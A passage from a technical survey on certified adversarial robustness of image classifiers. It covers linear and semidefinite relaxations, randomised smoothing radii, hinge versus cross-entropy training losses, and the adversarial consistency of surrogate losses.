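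Their choice has a simple interpretation. It places each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and the upper one is higher by −ul/(u − l). As Zhu and colleagues explain, the relaxed network is then linear, with an adversary who can perturb the input and also add a bounded amount at each unstable unit. The bound on a lead therefore has three parts:

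- the lead that the linear network assigns to the clean input;
- minus ε times the ℓ1 norm of that network's weights on the input;
- minus the most that the adversary can take away at the unstable units.

The ℓ1 norm appears for the same reason as in the linear classifier. For another ℓp adversary, the dual norm replaces it. One backward pass through a slightly modified network computes all three parts. In the example with ε = 1.5, the parallel lines also give 0.083, so the shortcut doesn't change the result there.

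This pass requires l and u for every hidden unit, which Wong and Kolter compute with the same method, one layer at a time. Because of this repetition, linear bounds take more computation in deep networks. According to Balauca and colleagues, the computation for DeepPoly, which uses a different lower line, grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP reduces this to linear growth by computing l and u for the hidden units with interval arithmetic and using linear bounds only for the final scores.

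The linear program provides a certified margin but does not require a particular loss. Wong and Kolter describe their objective as the worst-case loss over the relaxed set of outputs. Putting their C into max(0, 1 − C) gives a certified hinge loss, but later work often uses cross-entropy. Zhu and colleagues apply it to the lower bounds on the leads and attribute the same choice to a 2018 follow-up by Wong and others. Balauca and colleagues also use cross-entropy.

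Zhu and colleagues use little computation to measure how loose the bound is. They take the input perturbation that minimises the relaxed lead, run the real network on it and subtract the relaxed minimum from the real network's lead. That lead cannot be below the real network's true minimum, so the difference is at least as large as the error in the bound. In the example with ε = 1.5, the difference is 0.417, which is exactly the error. Adding this difference to the training loss encourages networks on which the bound is accurate, although Zhu and colleagues found it more effective to penalise differences in the hidden units.

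### Semidefinite relaxations

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds the margin of a network with one hidden layer using the margin's gradient. Moving from x to any point x′ in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x changes the margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the ball. If hidden unit j has weights u_j and output weight α_j, as in the previous section, the gradient is the sum of α_j·s_j·u_j over all units, where s_j is the slope of the unit's ReLU, either 0 or 1.

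The method then makes two relaxations:

1. It lets every s_j take any value between 0 and 1, even in combinations that no input produces. Finding the largest gradient norm becomes the maximisation of a quadratic function over a box. This is still hard, and resembles the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them.
2. It replaces the products of pairs of variables with the entries of a matrix P. A real table of products is always positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalues, and here its diagonal entries are at most 1. The method keeps these two conditions and drops the rest, which leaves a convex problem called a semidefinite program.

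Let S be the resulting bound on the gradient norm. For two classes, the certified margin is M − εS. With more classes, each pair of classes has its own S. The program depends on the weights but not on the input, so it only has to be solved once per pair for the whole dataset. S bounds the gradient norm at every possible input, so it is a Lipschitz constant of the margin for ℓ∞ perturbations.

For the network with two cancelling units, S = 1. The largest gradient in the relaxation comes from one active unit and one inactive unit, although the two are identical and always switch together. The certified margin is therefore 0.5 − ε:

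| Lower bound on the margin at x = 1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.1 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Semidefinite bound on the gradient | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order of these bounds is specific to this example. The linear relaxation does well here because it uses the range of x to determine which units are active, while S has to cover every input at once.

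Raghunathan and colleagues do not put the certified margin inside a hinge. They minimise an ordinary classification loss on the clean scores, for which they mention the hinge and cross-entropy as examples, plus a multiple of S for each pair of classes. If the classification loss is the hinge, the inequality used earlier for norm penalties relates the two constructions:

max(0, 1 − M + εS) ≤ max(0, 1 − M) + εS.

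With two classes and a coefficient of ε, their objective is therefore an upper bound on the average certified hinge loss. But its penalty on S, like weight decay, remains even when every example has a large margin.

Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would be slow. But any choice of variables in the dual problem gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues train these variables together with the weights. The slowest operation in each step is then finding the top eigenvector of a matrix. Their network for the MNIST digits had 4.2% clean error and at most 35% adversarial error at ε = 0.1. Wong and Kolter certified an error below 5.8% at the same radius, but with a deeper convolutional network, which the semidefinite method cannot handle. On small networks like those Raghunathan and colleagues used, Wong and Kolter's method had lower certified error but higher clean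 error.

Relaxations of this period were often loose on networks trained without them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), a second paper by the same authors, relaxes the ReLU itself, and its certificate applies to ReLU networks of any depth. The certificate gave meaningful guarantees on three networks trained without it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a restricted form of the attack problem. It proves that this relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explains why it is usually conservative for several layers.

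### The radius from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies the majority vote of a network's answers when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. It does not bound the original network, called the base classifier. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent class under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up.

Suppose first that the base classifier has a flat decision boundary at distance d from x. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the input across it, so the noisy input stays on the correct side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. So Φ⁻¹(p) = d/σ, which falls by exactly r/σ when the input moves a distance r towards the boundary.

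A flat boundary turns out to be the worst case. Brau and colleagues cite a lemma by Hadi Salman and others that applies to any base classifier, however irregular: Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most r/σ when the input moves a distance r. An adversary can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ. The leading class stays ahead as long as 2r/σ is less than the difference between them, which gives the certified radius

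R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this formula in 2019. For pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

This is a Lipschitz certificate in which the noise determines the Lipschitz constant. The divisor is 2/σ instead of √2·L because the lemma bounds the change in each class's transformed probability separately, not jointly.

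### A hinge on the certified radius

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, train the base classifier to increase this radius. They start by splitting the certified error at radius ε into two parts:

certified error = [the smoothed classifier is wrong] + [it is right, but R < ε].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can be 1, so the sum equals the certified error exactly. A loss that bounds each term from above therefore also bounds the certified error.

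For the classification error they use cross-entropy, which again has to be divided by ln 2 to bound the error. For the robustness error they use a hinge on the certified radius:

λ·max(0, ε + ε̃ − R) for correctly classified inputs, and 0 for the rest.

The extra radius ε̃ > 0 serves the same purpose as the buffer γ in the Lipschitz loss. If R < ε, the maximum is greater than ε̃, so the loss is greater than 1 as long as λ ≥ 1/ε̃. For example, with ε = 0.5, ε̃ = 0.25 and λ = 4, an input with R = 0.45 has a robustness loss of 1.2. The input with R = 0.64 is certified at the required radius but still has a loss of 0.44, because R is below the target ε + ε̃ = 0.75.

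Because the hinge applies only to correctly classified inputs, the robustness loss with these values jumps from 0 to 3 when an input goes from barely misclassified to barely correct. The gradient on either side of the boundary does not reflect this jump, so gradient descent can still correct the error through the cross-entropy term.

The radius must also have a usable gradient. Training estimates pA by counting votes over a few noisy copies of the input. A small change to the weights usually changes no vote, so the count has zero gradient, like the zero-one error. Zhai and colleagues therefore average the network's softmax outputs, which are positive, sum to 1 over the classes and change smoothly with the weights. The lemma behind the radius applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, so this soft smoothed classifier also has a valid radius, given by the same formula with average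 outputs in place of vote shares. As the softmax becomes sharper, the soft classifier and the vote-based one converge.

Maximising the radius directly would produce exploding gradients on the inputs that the network classifies most confidently, because the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) rises from about 6 at p = 0.9 to about 300 at p = 0.999. The hinge avoids this because it is flat once the radius exceeds ε + ε̃, which Zhai and colleagues prove keeps the slope bounded. This reason to prefer the hinge does not apply to a margin measured in ordinary scores.

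The CIFAR-10 experiments used 16 noisy copies of each image. With σ = 0.25, the settings correspond to a target radius of 1.0 and λ = 12. Since ε̃ need only be at least 1/12, the same hinge loss bounds the robustness error at every radius up to about 0.92.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The averages in the training loss only estimate pA and can be too high, but a certificate needs a lower bound on pA that holds with high probability. Zhai and colleagues derive one from Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least 1 − α, the true average is at least the observed average over k samples minus √(ln(1/α)/(2k)). The certificate can then use 1 minus this lower bound as an upper bound on pB, which simplifies the radius to σ·Φ⁻¹(lower bound on pA).

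For an observed average of 0.9, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the number of samples has a large effect:

| Noise samples | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.435 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.841 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.894 | 0.62 |

Sixteen samples are enough for a gradient step, but they do not certify the prediction for this input. The certification procedure uses one batch of noise to choose the leading class and a separate batch to estimate pA, so the choice does not bias the estimate.

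Replacing pB with 1 − pA does not change the radius when only two classes receive votes. With pA = 0.6, pB = 0.1 and the remaining votes spread over other classes, however, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the simplified one gives 0.13.

Finite sampling also limits the certified radius. With α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, even a unanimous vote shows only that pA is at least 0.99993. At σ = 0.25 this gives a radius of 0.95, slightly below the target of 1.0 in the training loss.

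Zhai and colleagues train the soft classifier but certify the one based on votes. They found that votes consistently gave larger certified radii, partly because counts allow a tighter confidence bound. The training loss is therefore computed for a different, though related, classifier from the one being certified, and only the certificate provides a guarantee.

Training with 16 noisy copies of each image took 504 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, about 16 times the 31 seconds that ordinary training took with one noisy copy. Adversarial training of a smoothed classifier took 1,990 seconds because it also runs an attack on every example.

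### Norms, costs and sources of looseness

The deterministic guarantees below assume exact arithmetic and correct code.

| Certificate | Perturbation norm | Guarantee | Cost | Where looseness enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | ℓ2 in the form above | deterministic | one forward pass per input, plus constraints on the weights during training | one constant covers all inputs; multiplying the layers' constants can overstate it |
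| Intervals | ℓ∞ | deterministic | about two forward passes per input | bounds on separate units ignore their common dependence on the input |
| Linear relaxation | ℓ∞, or another ℓp through the dual norm | deterministic | backward passes for every layer; grows with the square of the depth unless intervals bound the hidden units | the region around each unstable ReLU; the fixed choice of dual solution |
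| Semidefinite bound on the gradient, one hidden layer | ℓ∞ | deterministic | one program per pair of classes for the whole dataset; an eigenvector per pair at each training step | combinations of active units that no input produces; the matrix P |
| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 | probabilistic, with failure probability at most α per input | often thousands of forward passes per input | the confidence bound; replacing pB with 1 − pA; treating the boundary as the worst case |

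## Does the hinge train better certified networks than other losses?

A certified margin can be used in either a hinge loss or cross-entropy. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network with both. Each loss could trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy (1 minus the certified error), depending on its parameters, so the result was closer to a tie than to a win for the hinge. This makes sense because the hinge is a limiting case of cross-entropy when the two losses are written in a common form.

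### Offsets, temperatures and an extra class

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, certifying a radius ε requires a margin of √2·L·ε. Call the target margin m, so that the hinge is max(0, m − M). Brau and colleagues credit Tsuzuku and colleagues with a smooth version, which subtracts m from the true class's score before computing cross-entropy. Prach and Lampert added a temperature t that divides all the scores. With two classes, the loss is

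t · ln(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

As t approaches zero, this becomes the hinge. The two never differ by more than t·ln 2, which is 0.07 at t = 0.1.

GloRo's extra class gives nearly the same loss. With two classes and a correctly classified input, cross-entropy over the three scores equals ln(1 + e^(−M)·(1 + e^(√2·L·ε))), which is cross-entropy at t = 1 with an offset of ln(1 + e^(√2·L·ε)). If the required margin √2·L·ε is 0.2, the offset is 0.80, so the loss still has a large gradient with respect to the margin on inputs well past the point of certification.

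An extension called EMMA adjusts the scores of the wrong classes for each input before computing cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, the offset depends on the runner-up class, so the loss requires the full radius against that class rather than against every class equally.

### Which inputs get the gradient?

Consider a network with L = 1 and a required ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, a common choice for CIFAR-10. The required margin is then 0.2. An input with a margin of 0.05 is correct but uncertified, and one with a margin of 0.3 is narrowly certified. An input with a margin of 2 has a certified radius of 1.41, ten times the required radius.

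The table gives the size of each loss's slope at these margins, which determines how strongly training on an input favours a larger margin. It assumes two classes, and the target of 0.4 includes a buffer of 0.2.

| Loss | M = 0.05 | M = 0.3 | M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, target 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, no offset, t = 1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy, offset 0.4, t = 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
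| Cross-entropy, offset 0.4, t = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.73 | about 10⁻⁷ |
| GloRo, radius 36/255 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.23 |

The hinge ignores the easy input and weights the other two equally. It would give the same weight to an input with a margin of −5, which the network may never get right. Under plain cross-entropy, about four easy inputs together get as much weight as the uncertified one. Adding an offset at temperature t = 1 hardly changes this, but lowering the temperature to 0.1 nearly reproduces the hinge's weights.

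Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so it may be unable to give every example a large margin. Enlarging the margins of easy inputs can therefore leave smaller margins for others. Their theorem measures capacity by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random signs. As this capacity falls, the theorem's lower bound on the average margin loss over the training set rises.

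Singla and colleagues had earlier done the opposite, rewarding larger margins directly. They said that cross-entropy fails to increase the margins of Lipschitz networks, so they subtracted γ·max(M, 0) from it. With γ = 0.5, this adds 0.5 to every slope in the plain cross-entropy row and raises the easy input's share of the total push from 12% to 24%. Lai and colleagues object that the term's gradient is discontinuous at a margin of zero and that the term can dominate the rest of the loss.

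Their own logit-annealing loss, which they use to train BRONet, aims to increase the margins of most data points. Brau and colleagues explain that it pushes less on inputs whose margins are already comfortably above the target, which leaves more capacity for the others. The flat part of the hinge serves the same purpose, but the logit-annealing loss reduces the push gradually.

Whether training should keep increasing the margin on easy inputs depends on the goal. For certified accuracy at one fixed radius, extra margin on a training example that is already certified does not directly help, though it may help on similar test inputs. For the average certified radius, enlarging a large radius helps as much as enlarging a small one by the same amount.

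### How margin and temperature trade accuracy for robustness

Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by a parameter τ, so their τ is 1/t and a large τ means a low temperature. In an unconstrained network, training can undo any choice of τ by enlarging the scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of such a network grows without limit as training drives cross-entropy to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot enlarge its scores in this way, so τ has a lasting effect.

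When τ is small, cross-entropy is approximately ln 2 − τM/2, which is linear in the margin M, so training gives every input almost equal weight. A hinge does the same if its target is above every margin the network can reach. When τ is large and there is no offset, only inputs that are misclassified or nearly misclassified get much weight, as with a hinge whose target is close to zero. Changing the hinge's target margin therefore has a similar range of effects to changing the temperature of cross-entropy.

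To measure the effect, Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using cross-entropy and no data augmentation. Only τ changed between the following runs:

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | **62.8%** | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
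| 2 | 56.8% | **44.6%** | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | **36.2%** | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | **30.4%** |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best temperature τ falls steadily as the radius grows, from 8 for clean accuracy to 0.5 for the largest radius. Lowering τ from 8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 2% to 30%. The claim that cross-entropy fails to increase margins is therefore too strong in general, since whether it does depends on the temperature.

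Some of this gain comes from tighter certificates, which prove more of a network's actual robustness. At a radius of 36/255, the networks trained with temperatures τ = 8 and τ = 2 have nearly the same accuracy under a projected gradient attack (52.5% and 53.5%), but their certified accuracies differ by almost 14 points.

The comparison that includes the hinge used a smaller network, with 0.4 million parameters, and basic data augmentation. Béthune and colleagues trained this network repeatedly on CIFAR-10 with the hinge, cross-entropy and a combined loss, varying each loss's parameters. They also adjusted the learning rate, because these parameters rescale the gradient. They plotted clean accuracy against certified accuracy at 36/255 and found a front, a curve on which one accuracy can rise only if the other falls. Tuning any of the three losses moved the network along this curve.

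They also argue that one training run per method is not a proper comparison, because each run shows only one point on that method's front. Two losses could look very different only because their default parameters suit different radii. This experiment compares fronts and holds the architecture fixed, so it is better evidence than most, but it covers one small network, one dataset and one radius.

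### Adding a reward for the average margin

The combined loss in that experiment is

−M + α·max(0, m − M).

For a two-class network with a single 1-Lipschitz output, M is the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), and its absolute value is a certified radius. Minimising the first term therefore maximises the average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted negatively. The largest achievable difference between the average outputs on the two classes is the Wasserstein-1 distance, by a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein. This is the least average distance that the inputs of one class must move for their distribution to match that of the other.

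Training on the first term alone can produce a very poor classifier. Raising one margin from 2 to 3 improves the term as much as raising another from −0.5 to 0.5, although only the second change corrects an error. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier's error can be arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes do not overlap.

The hinge term corrects this by giving the combined loss a slope of size 1 + α below the target and 1 above it. With α = 10 and a target of 0.4, the three inputs in the earlier example have weights of 11, 11 and 1. As α grows, the loss gives more weight to inputs below the target relative to the average margin, and it approaches a pure hinge.

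A second experiment compared the combined loss with cross-entropy by training a three-layer network to memorise CIFAR-100 images with random labels. This tests how flexibly a 1-Lipschitz network can fit its training data. Training accuracy was 99.8% with the combined loss and 99.9% with cross-entropy. But 91% of the training images were certified at 36/255 with the combined loss, against 38% with cross-entropy. At 72/255 the figures were 19% and 2%. Accuracy on new images was 1% for both, which is chance level for 100 classes.

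The architecture, data and optimiser were the same, but the settings favoured the combined loss, which had a target margin of 36/255, or 0.14. Cross-entropy used τ = 256 and, with two classes, would lose 99% of its maximum slope by a margin of 0.018. It therefore provided almost no gradient to enlarge margins to the required size. The experiment shows the value of an explicit target margin, but a lower τ or an offset might have removed much of cross-entropy's disadvantage.

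### A hinge for randomised smoothing

In 2020, Zhai and colleagues compared MACER, their mixture of cross-entropy and a hinge on the certified radius, with cross-entropy alone, as used by Cohen and colleagues, and with adversarial training of the smoothed classifier by Salman and colleagues. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.25, where each middle column gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius:

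| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 |
| Cross-entropy plus hinge | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 |

MACER did better than cross-entropy at every radius, but adversarial training did better than MACER at radius 0.75. With σ = 1, the average radius was nearly equal for MACER (0.792) and adversarial training (0.787), while cross-entropy alone reached 0.458. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the order at σ = 0.25 was the same: 0.544 for MACER, 0.528 for adversarial training and 0.470 for cross-entropy.

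MACER differed in more than its loss. It trained for 440 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 150, and used 16 noisy copies of each image instead of one. The longer training does not seem to explain the result, since MACER still performed about as well as adversarial training when trained for 150 passes. The extra noisy copies probably explain part of it, since in a separate test of MACER, 16 copies gave higher certified accuracy than one at every radius.

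Zhai and colleagues also varied the weight λ of the hinge term within their method. A larger λ lowered clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy at large radii, while a low target for the hinge reduced certified accuracy at those radii. These tests isolate the hinge's effect better than the comparison with other methods does, and they show the same trade-off as in 1-Lipschitz networks.

### What do the strongest recent systems train with?

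Lai and colleagues report that BRONet, with its annealing loss, surpassed earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. BRONet also has a new orthogonal layer, so its overall lead does not show how much the loss contributed.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, later trained networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet they report certified accuracy up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models at an ℓ2 radius of 1. They attribute their results to two changes that don't involve the loss. Their optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal with little computation, and their network replaces convolutions with shifts of some features to neighbouring positions.

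The strongest interval-based methods combine a certified loss term with an adversarial one, as MTL-IBP does. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, whose certified term is cross-entropy on the interval bounds of the leads. Its adversarial term trains the network to match, on attacked inputs, the class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher assigns to the clean inputs.

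The teacher gives each margin a finite target. If it assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the target for the margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Unlike a hinge, this term also penalises a margin that exceeds its target.

The published certified accuracies, at ℓ∞ radii, show how much the objective matters:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
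|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone (IBP) | 56.0% | 35.3% | 19.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.4% | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| CC-DIST | 64.6% | 35.5% | 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 65.1% | 35.8% | 28.2% |
| SortNet | 56.9% | 40.4% | 18.2% |

The three mixtures, MTL-IBP, CC-DIST and AD-CERT, are within one point of one another at each radius. They beat interval bounds alone by about eight or nine points at the two smaller radii, but by less than one point at 8/255. SortNet, which uses a specialised 1-Lipschitz architecture instead of ReLUs, leads by more than four points at 8/255 but is far behind them at the smaller radii.

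A more controlled test in the same paper compared three ways of learning from a teacher, using the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier for each. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of the images and CC-DIST, which matches the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities, certified 59.8%. CC-DIST's originally published result was 64.6%, but the controlled runs used hyperparameters chosen for AD-CERT, and the paper identifies the teacher as the main remaining difference from the original set-up. Most of the 5.4-point advantage may therefore come from the set-up rather than the objective. None of the three objectives was a hinge, but a test of the hinge with interval bounds would have the same problem unless each loss were tuned separately.

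## Does minimising the surrogate lead to the least adversarial error?

Suppose training finds a classifier with the lowest possible average worst-case hinge loss on the population. If that average is 0.02, the classifier's adversarial error is at most 2%, because the hinge loss is an upper bound on the error. If the average is 0.9, the same bound allows an adversarial error of 90%, even if another classifier has an error of only 30%.

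Ruling out that second outcome requires a different property, called consistency. A surrogate loss is consistent if, whenever its risk approaches the lowest possible value, the error also approaches its lowest possible value. The hinge is consistent for clean error but not for adversarial error.

### Calibration and consistency

Most of the theory covers two classes. The label y is +1 or −1, the classifier has a single score f(x), and the margin is y·f(x). Let η be the probability that an input x has the label +1. If the classifier gives x the score s, its expected hinge loss there is

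η·max(0, 1 − s) + (1 − η)·max(0, 1 + s).

For η = 0.7, the minimum is 0.6, at s = 1. A negative score raises the chance of error at x from 0.3 to 0.7, and it also raises the expected hinge loss to at least 1. Both increases are at least 0.4. In general, a score with the wrong sign adds |2η − 1| to the error and at least as much to the hinge loss. Averaging over inputs gives

clean error − lowest clean error ≤ hinge risk − lowest hinge risk.

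A loss is calibrated if, at every input x and for every η, approaching the lowest expected loss means approaching the lowest chance of error. Consistency requires the same for whole distributions. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that calibration is always necessary for consistency, since a distribution may consist of one input. For clean error, calibration is also sufficient if the classifier can be any measurable function, because its score at one input then places no limit on its score at another. In that setting, a convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent exactly when its slope there is negative, so the hinge loss, whose slope at zero is −1, is consistent for clean error.

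These results depend on how one counts ties. Until now, a margin of zero has counted as an error whatever the label. When η = 1/2, a score of zero minimises the expected hinge loss, but under this convention it is wrong for both labels, while any other score is wrong half the time. Meunier and colleagues point out that no convex loss is consistent under this convention, even without an adversary. When studying consistency, one therefore has to count a score of exactly zero as a prediction of one fixed class.

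### One input with two equally likely labels

Minimising the worst-case hinge risk can fail to minimise adversarial error even when the distribution has a single input x and η = 1/2. Let the scores inside the perturbation set B(x) take both values 1/n and −1/n. If the label is +1, the adversary moves to a point with score −1/n, where the hinge loss is 1 + 1/n. If the label is −1, a point with score 1/n gives the same loss. The worst-case hinge risk is therefore 1 + 1/n.

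No classifier can have a worst-case hinge risk below 1, because the worst-case loss is at least the loss at x itself, and the average of max(0, 1 − s) and max(0, 1 + s) is at least 1 for any score s. The oscillating classifier's risk therefore approaches the optimum as n grows. But the adversary can always find a point with the wrong sign, so the classifier's adversarial error is 1 for every n, compared with 1/2 for a constant classifier.

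| Scores inside B(x) | Worst-case hinge risk | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 everywhere | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 at some points, −0.01 at others | 1.01 | 1 |
| 1 at some points, −1 at others | 2 | 1 |

The upper bound still holds, since 1 is less than 1.01, but the surrogate ranks classifiers near the optimum incorrectly. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version in which both classes are spread evenly over a ball of radius R and the adversary can move any input by 2R, so the example does not need a distribution concentrated on one point.

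In the clean argument, η = 1/2 is harmless because both predictions are wrong half the time. With an adversary, a classifier that gives both predictions within B(x) does worse than one that gives either prediction throughout it.

Frank and Niles-Weed identify the step where the proof fails. They compare the worst point in B(x) with the point chosen by an optimal attacker who must choose before seeing the classifier. As the worst-case surrogate risk approaches its minimum, the difference in loss between these two points must vanish. In the example, leaving x unchanged is an optimal attack. The average hinge loss is 1 at x and 1 + 1/n at the worst points, so the difference vanishes as n grows. The error is 1/2 at x and 1 at the worst points, so that difference stays at 1/2. When the scores are close to zero, the error can jump even if a continuous loss changes only slightly.

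### Losses that penalise indecision

A loss φ can avoid the problem by making scores near zero expensive when the labels are evenly balanced. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is all it takes. Let φ be continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, with φ(m) approaching zero for large margins m. Over all measurable functions and all distributions, its worst-case version is consistent for adversarial error if and only if some score s satisfies

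(φ(s) + φ(−s))/2 < φ(0).

No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity makes the left side at least φ(0).

| Loss | φ(0) | Lowest value of the left side | Consistent for adversarial error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1, 1/(1 + e^(m−1)) | 0.73 | 0.5, approached for large scores | yes |
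| Capped hinge, min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |

Meunier and colleagues had already shown that convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid are not calibrated for adversarial error, and that shifted losses, such as the one in the fourth row, are. They conjectured that the shifted losses are also consistent, but proved only the weaker result that a minimising sequence also reaches the lowest error against an optimal attacker who moves first. The 2023 theorem settled the conjecture.

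"Ramp loss" has two meanings in these papers. Meunier and colleagues use the name for a loss symmetric about a margin of zero. This loss fails for the same reason as the unshifted sigmoid. Elsewhere the term means the capped hinge, also called the ρ-margin loss, which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to ρ.

For the capped hinge, the simple inequality from the clean case also holds in the adversarial setting, so the excess adversarial error is at most the excess worst-case risk. The capped hinge's lowest expected loss at an input is the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is also the lowest chance of error. A minimax theorem extends this equality to the adversarial setting, so the lowest worst-case risk equals the lowest adversarial error. Because the capped hinge is an upper bound on the error, adversarial error is at most worst-case risk, and subtracting the common minimum from both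 sides gives the inequality.

The capped hinge and the shifted sigmoid are harder to minimise than the hinge. The capped hinge is flat below a margin of zero, so a misclassified example has no gradient, just as with the zero-one error. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat there. This matters because consistency describes only what happens if training reaches the minimum. Conversely, the counterexample shows that a bad sequence of classifiers exists for the hinge, but not that gradient descent would follow it.

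### Linear models and small networks

Training searches a restricted class of functions, such as networks of a fixed architecture, so calibration and consistency must be defined relative to the best member of that class. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) did this for ℓ2 perturbations in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They proved that the worst-case version of a convex, non-increasing loss is not calibrated for any class that contains the zero function and, for each input x, one function that is positive on all of B(x) and another that is negative on all of B(x).

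Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs satisfy these conditions on inputs further than ε from the origin. Awasthi and colleagues count ties as errors, but the result for these networks doesn't depend on that. If the score of such a network changes sign inside B(x), multiplying its output weights by 1/n produces the oscillating scores of the counterexample.

The worst-case capped hinge is calibrated for these networks if their output weights can be arbitrarily large. But within a restricted class, calibration no longer implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous loss that depends only on the margin is consistent for linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1 and no offset, and that worst-case versions of continuous, non-increasing losses are also inconsistent. In their proof, they label inputs in the unit disk with a linear rule w* and flip some labels at random, choosing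 unequal flipping rates so that w* still has the least adversarial error but the surrogate's minimum lies far from w*.

Calibration doesn't account for this because it is defined separately at each input, while the same w must be used for all inputs. The theorem disproved a 2020 claim by Han Bao and others that certain calibrated losses are consistent for linear models.

In a simulation by Awasthi and colleagues, minimising a surrogate did not find the linear classifier with the least adversarial error. They drew points uniformly from the unit circle, with 25% label noise on one quarter of it, and set ε to about 0.71. The best linear classifier had an adversarial error of 50.0%, while minimising either a hinge loss or a calibrated ramp loss gave 52.6%.

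### When zero loss is possible

All these failures occur only when the surrogate risk cannot reach zero. If some network in the class has zero certified hinge risk, minimising that risk drives it to zero. Adversarial error is at most the certified hinge risk, so it goes to zero as well. In this case, consistency follows from the upper bound alone.

If the classifier can be any function, minimising the surrogate leads to the least adversarial error when inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then score 1 throughout the perturbation sets of one class and −1 throughout those of the other, which makes its worst-case hinge risk zero. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves that if the lowest possible adversarial error is zero, a classifier's adversarial error is at most its worst-case surrogate risk divided by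 φ(0), for every loss φ with φ(0) > 0.

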